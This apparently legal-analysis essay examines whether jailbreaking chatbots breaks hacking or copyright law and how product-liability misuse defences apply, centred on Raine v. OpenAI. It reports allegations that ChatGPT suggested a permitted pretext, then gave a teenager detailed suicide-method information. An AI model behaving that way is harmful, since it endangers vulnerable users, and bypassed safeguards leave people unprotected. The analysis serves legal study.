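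The ruling was preliminary, and the judges left open contract claims, as well as hacking claims against companies whose agents act more independently. But it suggests that under the CFAA, responsibility for entering a system falls first on the person who directs the software. This removes a jailbreaker's possible excuse that the machine did it, but a hacking claim would still lack an access barrier that the jailbreaker bypassed.

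### Locks that don't have to be strong

Section 1201 forbids people to "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Under the statutory definition, a measure qualifies if its normal operation requires some information (such as a password), process (such as decryption) or treatment, applied with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. The definition sets no minimum strength, so a three-letter password would qualify as easily as a thirty-letter one. A stricter standard would also defeat the section's purpose, because it would exclude any lock that someone managed to circumvent.

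The definition of circumvention is also broad. It covers unscrambling or decrypting a work, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing the lock, without the owner's permission. Another part of the section forbids supplying tools for circumvention.

Section 1201 still requires a digital lock. Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET and IGN, sued OpenAI for copying its articles to train language models. It alleged that OpenAI's program had ignored the *robots.txt* files on its websites, which list pages that automated programs are asked not to visit. Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, dismissed the section 1201 claim on 15 December. Judge Stein held that the files no more control access to articles than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn, because a program can reach the pages by disregarding the request, without applying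 any information or process.

His second reason was that OpenAI had not circumvented anything, so the claim would have failed even if the files had been digital locks. Circumvention requires an act that disables or voids the lock, comparable to decrypting a file or breaking into a building, and OpenAI had at most ignored an instruction.

Ziff Davis then asked to add stronger allegations to its complaint. It alleged that reputable companies set their programs to obey robots.txt by default, that OpenAI had publicly encouraged website owners to rely on the files, and that OpenAI reconfigured its program after employees found that obeying them interfered with their work. Three days after his first ruling, Stein refused to allow the amendment because the files would stop a program only if its maker chose to obey them, so they still did not control access.

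This result is a problem for anyone who hopes to rely on the evidentiary function. If the new allegations were true, as Stein had to assume, they were excellent evidence that OpenAI knew of the limit and deliberately went past it. Under Pennsylvania's trespass statute, a person who walks past a sign with that sort of knowledge can be convicted. Under section 1201, OpenAI's knowledge made no difference because there was no lock for it to break.

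A robots.txt file can count as a lock in a different setting. Stein distinguished a 2007 case about the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, in which such a file prevented users from viewing archived copies of a site. The court in that case had found that the file was a technological measure, but warned that this wouldn't always be true. The archive's software enforced the request in the file, while OpenAI's program allegedly did not enforce a similar request.

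Goldman, in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, thinks the Ziff Davis decision could also influence hacking cases. The decision concerns only section 1201, but if robots.txt doesn't control access to a site, it is hard to see how the file could be one of *Van Buren*'s gates. He would cite the decision if he were defending someone who runs a scraper, a program that collects web pages in bulk. He also considers section 1201 an unnatural tool for stopping scrapers.

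### When an anti-bot system counts

Courts have been more receptive to measures that block programs. Google protects its search results with SearchGuard, which blocks bots with CAPTCHAs and other tests. Reddit, whose discussions appear in those results under licence, sued SerpApi for selling a tool that allegedly gets past SearchGuard, and sued Perplexity for using it. In late July 2026 a federal judge allowed the main section 1201 claims to proceed.

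The defendants reasonably objected that SearchGuard couldn't be controlling access to search results that anybody with a browser can read. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), a summary of the decision, quotes the court's reply. SearchGuard can control access without shutting everyone out because it distinguishes between people and programs, much as a facial-recognition system might open the door of a home "for residents but not for other visitors".

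Kerr reached the opposite conclusion about much the same technology because he was applying the hacking law. In his view, a bot's visit is ultimately a visit by the person who runs it, and a site that uses a CAPTCHA is still open to that person. Section 1201, the digital-lock law, requires only that visitors go through some process to reach the work, even if the system doesn't identify them. SearchGuard plausibly imposes such a process, though the judge has so far considered only whether Reddit's allegations, if true, would support a claim.

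The court also distinguished SerpApi, which supplied the tool, from Perplexity, which allegedly set the terms of the searches and ran them itself. Reddit could therefore pursue Perplexity as a direct circumventor. In the Amazon case, Perplexity had provisionally escaped liability for access because its instructions went through the customer's own computer. A company that builds an AI agent can't assume that responsibility will always pass to the user.

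Google's own suit against SerpApi over the same lock was less successful. On 20 July 2026 a federal court in California dismissed Google's section 1201 claims. Search Engine World's *In a Win for SEO’s and Webmasters, Googles’ SERPAPI “Scraping” Lawsuit Tossed* quotes the court's ruling that SearchGuard "cannot be said to effectively control access" where results contain no copyrighted content. For results that do contain protected material, such as licensed images, the court gave Google 21 days to amend its complaint and allege that the copyright owners had authorised SearchGuard to protect their work. Reddit's complaint addressed that point by describing specific terms in its agreement with Google that required protection against unauthorised access.

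SearchGuard was no weaker in the California case than in Reddit's. The cases differed in the evidence that SearchGuard protected a copyrighted work and that the work's owner wanted access restricted.

### Why section 1201 fits jailbreaking badly

In October 2024 the US Copyright Office said that jailbreak prompts alone do not violate section 1201. The later decisions give this view some support, though none of them involved a jailbreak.

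The answer a chatbot refuses to give is often not a copyrighted work behind a digital lock. If a chatbot declines to explain how to make a poison and a user gets the explanation anyway, the user has bypassed a restriction on dangerous information, and copyright doesn't protect information as such. By the California court's reasoning, a safeguard with no protected work behind it doesn't control access in the sense the statute requires, even if it stops almost everyone.

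Some cases do involve a protected work. Ziff Davis alleged that language models can memorise parts of their training material and reproduce long passages word for word. A publisher might license its articles to an AI company on condition that the chatbot never print them in full, and the company might install an output filter to enforce this. If a user got past the filter, the facts would be closer to those of the Reddit case, where the court accepted a fairly general authorisation from the copyright owner. The publisher would still have to show that the filter met the legal definition of a digital lock. That definition assumes that there is some authorised way in, such as entering a password, and a filter that withholds a passage from everybody doesn't provide one.

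Whether a jailbreak is circumvention is more debatable. OpenAI's program allegedly just ignored a request, which is like walking past a sign. A jailbreaker does something to the system to change its response, which sounds more like "bypassing." A court that took the Copyright Office's view would have to explain how a cleverly worded prompt differs from picking a lock. The best explanation is probably that prompting is the ordinary way to use a chatbot, and that the user hasn't disabled anything, so the safeguard still works for the next user. But the same could be said of guessing a password, so this argument isn't enough on its own.

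### How strong a barrier has to be

Neither law requires a barrier to stop a minimum number of people. Under Kerr's test, guessing even a very simple password is trespass, because the password separates the account holder from everyone else. A filter that stops 90% of misusers might not count as a barrier under the same test if it never checks who they are. Safeguards may therefore rank quite differently under the CFAA than they would for a potential victim.

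Section 1201 is easier to satisfy than hacking law in one respect, because a CAPTCHA, which Kerr dismisses as a speed bump, may well count as a digital lock. But the section protects only copyrighted works, and most chatbot refusals serve other purposes.

A record of refusals can still matter under the CFAA, which punishes only intentional access. If a banned user returns with someone else's password, earlier refusals and warnings would help show that she knew she was unwelcome. A prosecutor would still need the password to prove that there was a gate, whereas painted posts were enough at the disused quarry.

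An AI company that wanted hacking law to back its safeguards would gain more by changing the type of safeguard it uses than by improving the ones it has. It could restrict its most dangerous capabilities to vetted accounts, as OpenAI's vetted-access programme does to some extent. Anyone who borrowed a vetted user's login would then be bypassing authentication. How much harm this prevented would depend on how carefully the company vetted users and how well those users guarded their passwords, but neither matters under Kerr's test.

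## Product liability: when a user's misuse excuses the maker

A user who jailbreaks a chatbot may break no hacking law but still hurt someone with its output. The victim may then sue the chatbot's maker, which usually has far more money than the user. The maker would likely argue that the user caused the harm, and a record of refusals that the user got around would support that argument. Whether it succeeds depends largely on *product liability*, the law that decides when makers and sellers must pay for injuries from their products.

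American courts recognise three kinds of defect. A soda bottle that explodes because of a flaw in the glass has a manufacturing defect, since it isn't what the maker intended. A bulldozer built as planned, without mirrors, has a design defect if the plan was unsafe. The third kind is a lack of adequate warnings or instructions. Disputes about chatbot safeguards mostly concern design and warnings, because every user gets much the same refusals and filters.

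### Two tests for a bad design

In August 1970 Ray Barker was filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader on a building site in Santa Cruz, California. He had driven it only a few times, and the ground sloped sharply in several directions. When his load of lumber seemed to tip, his co-workers shouted at him to jump. He jumped, and a falling piece of lumber hit him. Barker's experts blamed the loader, which had no seat belts, roll bar or outriggers (arms that steady a machine against the ground). Lull Engineering, its maker, blamed Barker for using it on unsuitable terrain. The jury sided with Lull by ten votes to two.

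Justice Tobriner (1978), in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co*, reversed the verdict for California's highest court. The trial judge had told jurors to consider whether the loader was unreasonably dangerous "for its intended use", which could excuse a maker even when workers commonly used a machine in some other way. Tobriner set out two tests instead, and an injured person can win under either one:

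- **Consumer expectations.** The product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when somebody used it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way.
- **Risk and benefit.** The design caused the injury, and the maker can't prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

Under the risk-benefit test, jurors consider how grave and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what drawbacks it would have had. Tobriner put the burden of proof on the maker because the maker has most of the technical knowledge. He didn't want to rely on consumer expectations alone because people often don't know how safe a product could be, and they may expect very little safety from a dangerous one. The court had already held that a lawn mower with an unguarded hole could be defective even though the hole was obvious.

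Both tests belong to *strict liability*, under which the injured person doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. Jurors judge the product with hindsight, so even a maker that took reasonable precautions can lose.

Under the risk-benefit test, jurors in a chatbot case would have to compare the existing safeguards with stronger ones, counting over-refusal as a drawback of the stronger ones. OpenAI's own test results could be evidence about feasibility. For example, GPT-6 Astra's trained refusals held up far better against adversarial biology requests than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Somebody injured with the older model's help could cite the newer model as proof that a safer design was possible. OpenAI could answer that it had other filters in place, and that it didn't yet know how to do better. The second answer might carry some weight, because the state's jury instruction, which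 CLM's *California Product Liability Resources* reproduces, refers to what was feasible "at the time of manufacture".

A safeguard's likelihood ratio has almost no place in this comparison. The knee-high fence, for example, provides excellent evidence of intent but barely changes how likely the harm is. A company that wants to use that evidence has to make a separate argument about misuse.

### When misuse is a defence

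A maker that raises the *misuse defence* argues that a user's improper use of the product, not a defect, caused the harm. Under instruction 1245 from the Judicial Council of California, the maker must prove that someone misused or modified the product after it left the maker's possession, and that this was "so highly extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable". If the maker proves this, jurors treat the misuse as the sole cause of the harm.

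According to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1203. Strict Liability*, a claimant must first offer evidence that the injury happened during an intended or reasonably foreseeable use before the burden of proving misuse shifts to the maker. If misuse was only one cause of the harm, the defence is partial and jurors divide the fault. For example, if they set an injured user's damages at $1 million and found the user 60% at fault and the maker 40%, the user would recover $400,000.

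The instruction doesn't mention whether the misuse was deliberate. This is a serious problem for a company that relies on its log of refusals as evidence, because the log proves what the user knew, while the defence depends on what the company should have expected. Deliberate misuse can be predictable. Grosse and Ebert's survey showed that jailbreaking is common, and AI companies test their models against it before release, so a company would struggle to convince a jury that a jailbreak was highly extraordinary.

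The company also would not need to have foreseen the exact prompt. The council's notes on the instruction quote a ruling that the test is whether the maker could foresee the risk of harm, not the particular act that caused it. But the defence does sometimes succeed. In another case in the notes, about an industrial machine called a rewinder, an appeals court agreed that a worker's misuse was so extreme that it was the only cause of his injury. Juries usually decide what was foreseeable, unless the facts leave no room for reasonable disagreement.

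The word "reasonably" in "reasonably foreseeable misuse" gives makers little guidance. In *Failure to Follow Warnings and Instructions*, published in *In Compliance Magazine*, the product liability lawyer Kenneth Ross notes that courts have called similar conduct foreseeable in one case and unforeseeable in another. One judge wrote that the term doesn't cover "the far reaches of pessimistic imagination", which sounds sensible but doesn't help a designer much. Ross adds that a maker can make misuse more foreseeable by designing a product that is awkward to use as intended. By that reasoning, a chatbot that declines many harmless requests makes misuse more foreseeable, because ordinary users then have a reason to look for ways around its refusals.

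The American Law Institute's third *Restatement of Torts* covers misuse in comment p to section 2 of its 1998 volume on products. Under that comment, misuse can affect whether a product was defective, what caused the injury, and how to divide responsibility. Makers must account for foreseeable misuse in their designs, but some conduct is so unreasonable, unusual and costly to avoid that they have no duty to design or warn against it. Cost matters here in a way it doesn't under California's instruction, and a company could argue that stopping the most skilled jailbreakers would make its chatbot useless to everyone else.

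### Why a warning doesn't replace a safer design

Warnings used to give makers more protection. Under the second *Restatement*, a seller who gave a warning could assume that people would read and heed it, and a product that was safe when the warning was followed was not defective. Under that rule, a clear refusal or a line in the terms of use might have been a nearly complete defense to a lawsuit.

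The third *Restatement* rejected this approach in comment l to section 2. If a maker can reasonably design a risk out of a product, it must do so rather than rely on "a warning that leaves a significant residuum of such risks". Makers know that people miss, forget or ignore warnings. A Massachusetts court had already held in 1978 that a designer can't escape liability just by warning of a serious injury that a slight design change would prevent.

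A warning can still be enough when no reasonable design would remove the danger. Otherwise, Ross points out, companies could sell only products with no significant risk. Some states go further. In 2023 the Indiana Court of Appeals considered the case of a man who died after using a flame to cut an empty drum. A prominent label warned against this because the drum could explode even when empty. The court held that the seller could not reasonably have expected anyone to ignore the label. This conclusion is strange, because a seller would be unlikely to print such a label unless it thought somebody might cut the drum. Staff at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission have sometimes taken the opposite view, that a product may be defective if people predictably ignore its warnings and a safer design was possible.

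A chatbot's refusal is part of its design, like a metal guard over a blade, to the extent that it withholds the dangerous answer. If a user gets the answer anyway, the refusal is only a message that the request was off limits. Under comment l, a company couldn't rely on that message if it could have blocked the answer with a filter at reasonable cost.

Warnings also depend on a reader who wants to stay safe. A warning label on a drum gives a worker a reason to put down the torch. But a user who plans to attack somebody already knows the information is dangerous, and the intended victim never sees the warning.

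### The removed guards

New York has given makers more protection, at least when somebody has damaged a guard. Gerald Robinson was 17 and had worked for about three weeks at Plastic Jewel Parts, where he ran a moulding machine that closed two plates around hot plastic. The machine's maker, Reed-Prentice, had put a safety gate with a Plexiglas window in front of the plates, and the machine couldn't run while the gate was open. Plastic Jewel wanted to mould beads onto a continuous nylon cord, which the closed gate prevented, so it cut a 6-by-14-inch hole in the window. In October 1971 Robinson's hand went through the hole and the plates closed on it.

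Reed-Prentice knew about the holes. Its representatives had visited the factory and seen two identical machines with the same alteration. The company complained in a letter that its customer had "completely flaunted the safeties built into this machine", and it refused to change the gate. A jury put 40% of the liability on Reed-Prentice and the rest on Plastic Jewel.

In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co*, Chief Judge Cooke (1980) threw out the verdict against the maker because the machine was safe when it left the maker and the accident could not have happened with the gate intact. He held that foreseeability doesn't matter when a third party consciously bypasses a safety feature. Makers don't have to build machines that nobody can abuse, or guards that nobody can get around, because such a duty would make them liable for practically every injury. This rule would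 be very favorable to AI companies.

Judge Fuchsberg dissented, comparing the sale to giving a loaded gun to a boy. Plastic Jewel had already bought three such machines and had repeatedly asked Reed-Prentice for a gate that suited its work. An expert testified that controls requiring both hands would have cost $200, and a vertical gate $400 to $500. Either change would have added less than 2% to the machine's $28,000 price.

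The dissenting judge had the better argument on these facts, because the machine could not do the job the buyer wanted it for until somebody cut the hole. The majority's rule moved responsibility from the maker to the employer, but workers' compensation law generally prevents employees from suing their employers. Robinson, who hadn't altered the machine, therefore bore part of the loss.

Six years later the same court limited the rule. Pablo Lopez was left quadriplegic by an accident on a forklift whose overhead guard his employer had removed. The employer did this so that the forklift could work inside trucks, according to the lower court's report of *Lopez v. Precision Papers, Inc*. Lopez argued that the maker, Clark Equipment, had made the guard easy to remove so it could sell a more versatile machine, and should have foreseen that people wouldn't always put it back. In *Lopez v. Precision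 Papers, Inc* (1986), the New York Court of Appeals let his claim go to trial because there was evidence that Clark had purposely built the forklift to run without the guard, which made removing it different from cutting through a gate.

The makers and sellers won a later forklift case, which the New York Appellate Digest summarises. The forklift had come with a safety switch that would have prevented the accident, but a third party had disabled it.

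Luis Liriano, also 17, was in his first week in a supermarket's meat department when he lost his hand and lower forearm in a grinder. Bowbeer and Killoran (1999), in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, report that three rivets had held the grinder's guard in place for more than 30 years, until the supermarket forced it off a few weeks before the accident. The facts resemble Robinson's, and Liriano's design claim failed. But Hobart, the maker, had learned over the years that buyers were removing guards, and it began putting warnings on new grinders in 1962, just after it sold this one.

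The New York Court of Appeals held in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp.* (1998) that a maker may still owe a warning when a modification to the product rules out a design claim. A label costs much less than a tamper-proof machine, so the reasons for limiting the duty to design apply less strongly to the duty to warn. A federal appeals court then upheld the jury's finding against Hobart. It compared the missing warning to a sign on a steep road, where drivers can see the slope but may not know there is a detour.

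Bowbeer, a lawyer at the manufacturer 3M, and Killoran, a partner at a law firm, strongly criticised the federal ruling. Their best point, on causation, is that another warning label was unlikely to have saved Liriano's hand, since he could not read English and one label had already come off the grinder. The jury seems to have thought Hobart's part was small, since it assigned the company 5% of the responsibility and the supermarket 95%. A second jury later assigned a third of the responsibility to Liriano.

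### Is a prompt like a hole in the gate?

An AI company defending itself in New York would say that Cooke's reasoning applies beyond the saw, because it rested on somebody having consciously bypassed a built-in safety feature. A user who keeps rewording a request after several refusals does the same, and the result is similar because the safeguard no longer protects anybody in that conversation. Nobody knows how to build a useful chatbot that no prompt can get past. If the company had to pay whenever someone got past its safeguards, it would be close to insuring the public against its users' crimes, which is the sort of open-ended duty that Cooke rejected. The company also wouldn't have to show that jailbreaks were unforeseeable.

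The injured person would answer that a prompt does not alter the chatbot. Plastic Jewel made a safe machine dangerous, while a chatbot that gives a forbidden answer is in the same condition as when the company released it. Typing is also how everyone uses the product. If operators could have opened Reed-Prentice's gate by speaking to it persuasively, a court would surely have found the gate defective. Cooke accepted that makers must plan for some unintended uses, such as prying open cans with a screwdriver.

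The injured person has the stronger case when a chatbot runs on the company's own servers. Cooke measured a maker's duty at the moment the product left the maker's control, and a chatbot run this way never leaves it. The company can watch for new jailbreaks and change the safeguards for every user at once, whereas Reed-Prentice would have had to send somebody to the customer's factory. A court might still side with the company after a long and skilled attack, especially one that got past several independent filters.

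The company has a stronger defense if it has released a model for people to download and run themselves. Someone who retrains that model to remove its refusals has changed the product after it left the company's control, much as Plastic Jewel did. But if the company had supplied a setting for turning a filter off, the case would look more like *Lopez*, because users would be removing a guard that the company had designed to be removable.

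The claim that typing a prompt is ordinary use can shield a user from liability in one area of law and expose the company to it in another. A jailbreaker can use it to argue that a prompt doesn't circumvent a digital lock under section 1201. A victim can use it to argue that the company's product failed during normal operation. Both may be right, in which case the company would be liable and the user would not, even though the user acted on purpose.

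### Are chatbots products?

These rules apply only if a court accepts that a chatbot is a product. The leading American decision came on 21 May 2025, in a suit against Character Technologies, whose Character.AI app lets people talk to invented characters. Megan Garcia alleged that her 14-year-old son had become obsessed with the app before his death by suicide. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that strict product liability covers tangible goods, not software.

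Judge Anne Conway rejected that argument in part. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, she treated the app as a product to the extent that the alleged defect was in its design, but not to the extent that it was in the ideas or expressions within the app. She let several claims proceed, including wrongful death, and dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025).

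The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) decided only whether the case could go ahead. At that stage a judge takes the claimant's allegations as true, so Conway didn't find that the app was defective. A ruling by one trial judge also doesn't bind other courts.

Her distinction is easy to apply to a missing age check, which is design, and to a character's political opinions, which are expression. It is harder to apply to filters. A filter is a technical component that engineers choose and adjust, but it works by screening words, so a company could argue that a jury demanding a stricter filter is demanding different speech. Conway wrote that she was not prepared to hold that a language model's output is speech. The free-speech group FIRE's case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, criticises her analysis of that question as cursory.

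Later suits will test the rule on other facts. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, a case about another teenager's death, OpenAI has raised misuse as a defence. Another suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss that suit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The outcome may depend on whether the court asks if OpenAI could have foreseen that some users would plan violence, which is easy to predict, or if it could have identified this man in advance, which is very difficult.

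### The European directive

European law is clearer on whether software counts as a product. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 expressly includes software, and its preamble mentions AI systems. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while a 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. A substantial modification can count as a new release, so a big enough update could bring an old chatbot under the new rules.

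Under the directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use. According to the preamble, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as a machine operator's lapse of attention or the predictable behaviour of children. A curious teenager who rephrases a refused question probably fits that description, but an adult who spends a week trying to defeat a chatbot's safeguards may not. The preamble also says that warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, a position close to that of comment l.

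The directive treats an injured user differently from someone the user injures. If the injured person was partly at fault, a court may reduce or eliminate what the company owes them. A user who got past repeated refusals and came to harm could therefore lose some or all of the compensation, and the record of those refusals would be valuable evidence for the company. But if a defect and a third party's act together caused the damage, the company's liability to the victim stays the same. The preamble gives the example of a third party who exploits a cybersecurity weakness in a product. Someone attacked by a jailbreaker could make a similar argument, and proof that the jailbreaker acted deliberately would not reduce the claim. The company could only try to recover money from the jailbreaker afterwards.

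The victim would still have to show that the chatbot was defective, and a successful jailbreak doesn't prove that by itself. Courts may presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim has shown that it is likely. The directive also covers only certain losses, mainly death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used for work. Someone who lost savings to a scam written with a jailbroken chatbot's help would need another legal basis for a claim.

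Makers can't always rely on the product's condition at the time of sale, as Reed-Prentice did. They can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they released the product, but not if it comes from software or updates within their control, or from their failure to supply a necessary safety update. A company that learned of a working jailbreak after release and didn't fix it could well lose this defence.

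Companies can't avoid these duties by contract either. A clause in the terms of use that excluded liability to injured people would have no effect on a claim under the directive. A company could still use the terms to show that an injured user had agreed not to bypass the safeguards and was therefore partly at fault. That argument wouldn't work against an injured bystander who never agreed to the terms.

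## The ChatGPT death and injury lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. OpenAI responded that Adam had misused the chatbot and worked around its safeguards. *Raine v. OpenAI* could therefore show how far a record of warnings can shift responsibility from a company to a user who died.

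### What the parents allege

According to Raine and Raine's *First Amended Complaint* (October 2025), Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding in it by late autumn. By March he was spending nearly four hours a day on it. His parents allege that the chatbot gave him detailed information about suicide methods, discouraged him from confiding in his mother, and offered to help him write a farewell note. They quote long stretches of the chats, but OpenAI objects in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint used portions "that require more context". No court has decided whether the parents' account is accurate.

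Much of the complaint concerns changes to the safeguard. OpenAI's July 2022 guidelines required the chatbot to meet requests for self-harm content with a refusal such as "I can't answer that". In May 2024, five days before releasing GPT-4o, the model Adam used, the company replaced those guidelines with the Model Spec. The new rules required the chatbot to encourage people in distress to seek support and to give them crisis resources, but it "should not change or quit the conversation". A February 2025 revision left self-harm off the list of disallowed content and put it under a heading about taking extra care in risky situations.

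The parents say OpenAI weakened the rule to keep users engaged. But the new policy makes some sense, because a chatbot can keep talking with a distressed person and still withhold dangerous information. The February version also barred the chatbot from encouraging or enabling self-harm. If the chatbot's answers were quoted accurately and completely, they violated both the older and newer policies.

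### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025. In the central sentence, quoted by Futurism, the company argued that, to the extent anything could be called a cause, the harm resulted "in whole or in part" from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". Defendants usually list every defence they might want, since they can lose the ones they leave out, so readers can't tell from the five overlapping terms which argument OpenAI would press at trial. The phrase "in whole or in part" leaves room for both the complete and partial versions of California's misuse defence.

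Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations* lists three rules that OpenAI accused Raine of breaking: users under 18 need a parent's consent, and nobody may use ChatGPT for self-harm or bypass its protective measures. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*, OpenAI's lawyers also argued that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past warnings. They said the chatbot had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times.

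OpenAI also denied that ChatGPT caused the death. Its filing said Adam had told the chatbot that he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it (Insurance Journal, 2025). It said he had also told the chatbot that he reached out to people around him and that they ignored him (MLex, 2025).

OpenAI could win on causation even if its safeguards were worthless, and if it lost on that issue, it could still reduce the damages by proving misuse. The two sides partly agree about Adam's history, because his parents quote him as saying he had been suicidal since he was about eleven. But the parents allege only that the chatbot was a *substantial factor* in his death, which doesn't have to be the only cause. They also allege that it discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led someone to stop him. If that is true, OpenAI can't treat his isolation as entirely separate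 from what its product did.

### How Adam allegedly broke the rules

Teenagers could break the age rule just by using ChatGPT without a parent's permission. Raine and Raine allege that OpenAI did not check ages before giving people access, and that ChatGPT's memory feature had recorded that Adam was 16. Breaking this rule reveals very little about what a teenager intends to do with the chatbot.

The self-harm rule is harder to interpret. The terms prohibited asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm, according to a Guardian report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, but the Model Spec instructed the chatbot to keep talking with people who raised the subject. The two rules don't strictly conflict, because a user can describe despair without asking for advice, but a 16-year-old in crisis may not notice when he has moved from describing to asking.

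Only the third rule concerns circumvention. According to the complaint, Adam asked a dangerous question in March 2025, and the chatbot itself suggested a permitted purpose for which it could help. It added that it was also there for him if he was asking for personal reasons. It resisted his next question and gave him crisis resources. He then claimed the permitted purpose in one short sentence, and it answered in detail.

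His parents write that ChatGPT "taught Adam how to circumvent its safety protocols". They partly accept OpenAI's account, because they concede that he circumvented something. But if they are right, the idea came from the product, and he needed no skill or persistence. That would be much closer to the case of Lopez's forklift, whose maker had allegedly designed it to run with its guard removed, than to Plastic Jewel cutting a hole in a steel machine's gate.

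The parents also allege that the Model Spec instructed the chatbot to "assume best intentions" and not to ask users to clarify what they meant. Trusting users is generally reasonable, since most people who give an innocent purpose for a dark question are probably telling the truth, and refusing them all would deny help to many honest users. But Adam had allegedly been telling the same chatbot for months that he wanted to die, which made an innocent purpose much less believable from him than from a stranger.

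OpenAI's account also has to explain the final conversation, in which, according to the complaint, Adam told the chatbot plainly what he was asking about and it replied, "I know what you're asking, and I won't look away from it." A disguise three weeks earlier doesn't explain that answer. OpenAI could still argue that the earlier conversations made the later one possible, or that the full transcript reads differently. It submitted the transcripts under seal, so the public can't read them. In December 2025 the company said that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed and that it would follow the court's decision.

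Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025). His colleague Eli Wade-Scott told PolitiFact that it was disingenuous for OpenAI to shift liability. Edelson's point doesn't require Adam to have obeyed the terms, because California's misuse defence depends on what the maker could have foreseen, and a use that breaks the rules can still be foreseeable.

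OpenAI's rules help to prove this, since a company that prohibits self-harm and the bypassing of safeguards has evidently thought of both. The February 2025 Model Spec even gave "providing self-harm instructions" as an example of harm that could come from following a user's instructions. This makes "unforeseeable use" the least convincing of OpenAI's five terms. The company could say that it foresaw the risk and took reasonable precautions, but that would answer the claim that it was careless without showing that Adam's use was extraordinary.

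### What more than 100 referrals prove

The referrals are good evidence that Adam knew ChatGPT could point him towards help. They are weaker evidence of whether the safeguard worked, because a referral doesn't withhold anything. A user who keeps typing after seeing a hotline number has ignored a warning, but has bypassed a restriction only if the chatbot was also refusing to answer.

Raine and Raine allege that the chatbot only sometimes added crisis resources to the dangerous information it gave, and that it often gave no warning at all, even in a first exchange. OpenAI's count of referrals is compatible with both allegations. The share of Adam's dangerous requests that the chatbot refused, and kept refusing when he asked again, would be a more useful measure of prevention, because a chatbot could make 100 referrals and still eventually answer every dangerous request.

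OpenAI's count of more than 100 referrals is hard to judge without knowing how many messages called for one. Adam's parents allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content. If exactly 100 of those messages had received a referral, the share would be about 27%. The true share could be higher, because OpenAI said "more than" 100, or lower, because some referrals may have followed messages that the systems didn't flag. Neither figure shows whether referrals became rarer as the conversations grew longer, which matters because OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations.

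The parents' counts have a similar flaw. They allege that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. Some of those mentions could be the same hotline referrals that OpenAI cites in its defence, because the main American hotline is called the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline.

Getting past a safeguard that weakens in long conversations is also poor evidence of intent. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that the chatbot might correctly suggest a hotline at first but "eventually offer an answer that goes against our safeguards" after many messages. A user could get past such a safeguard just by continuing to talk, and many people who never meant to break a rule also talked for a long time.

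The parents use this admission but don't rely on it entirely. They call the explanation about long conversations a distraction from what they consider the real problem, the decision to drop the refusal rule. In its misuse defence, OpenAI can at least say that it had built a safeguard if that safeguard weakened during long conversations. But if OpenAI had removed the relevant refusal, Adam could hardly have bypassed it, and the company would have to identify another safeguard that he did bypass.

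### The same log as evidence of what OpenAI could have known

To prove that Adam ignored ChatGPT's warnings, OpenAI has to show when the chatbot gave them and what he had just written. Those records also show how often the chatbot responded to signs of danger. More referrals make it harder for Adam's parents to argue that nobody told him to seek help, but also for OpenAI to argue that it had no indication he needed it.

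Evidence that a user got around a safeguard usually counts against them because it suggests a bad purpose. Self-harm safeguards are different because they are meant to protect the person who gets around them. If Adam kept asking after dozens of warnings, he was most likely in serious danger and the warnings weren't helping. OpenAI would then be somewhat like the train driver in the second *Restatement of Torts*, who can't rely on having blown the whistle once he sees that it isn't working.

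Raine and Raine support this argument with figures that they attribute to OpenAI's moderation technology, which gives messages and images a probability of containing harmful content:

- Of the 377 flagged messages, 181 scored above 50% for self-harm and 23 scored above 90%.
- The number of flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025.
- A picture that Adam uploaded in his last conversation, which his parents say showed preparations for suicide, scored 0%.

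The number of high scores matters more than any one score. Suppose, with invented figures, that a user who is not at risk sends 10,000 messages and the filter wrongly scores one in 2,000 above 90%. That user would get five such scores on average. If the errors were independent, the chance of getting 23 or more would be roughly four in a billion. Real errors aren't independent, because a crime novelist could set off the filter every day for a month. But a person who read the novelist's messages could probably tell quickly that the novelist wasn't at risk, so a high total would at least be a good reason to have someone look.

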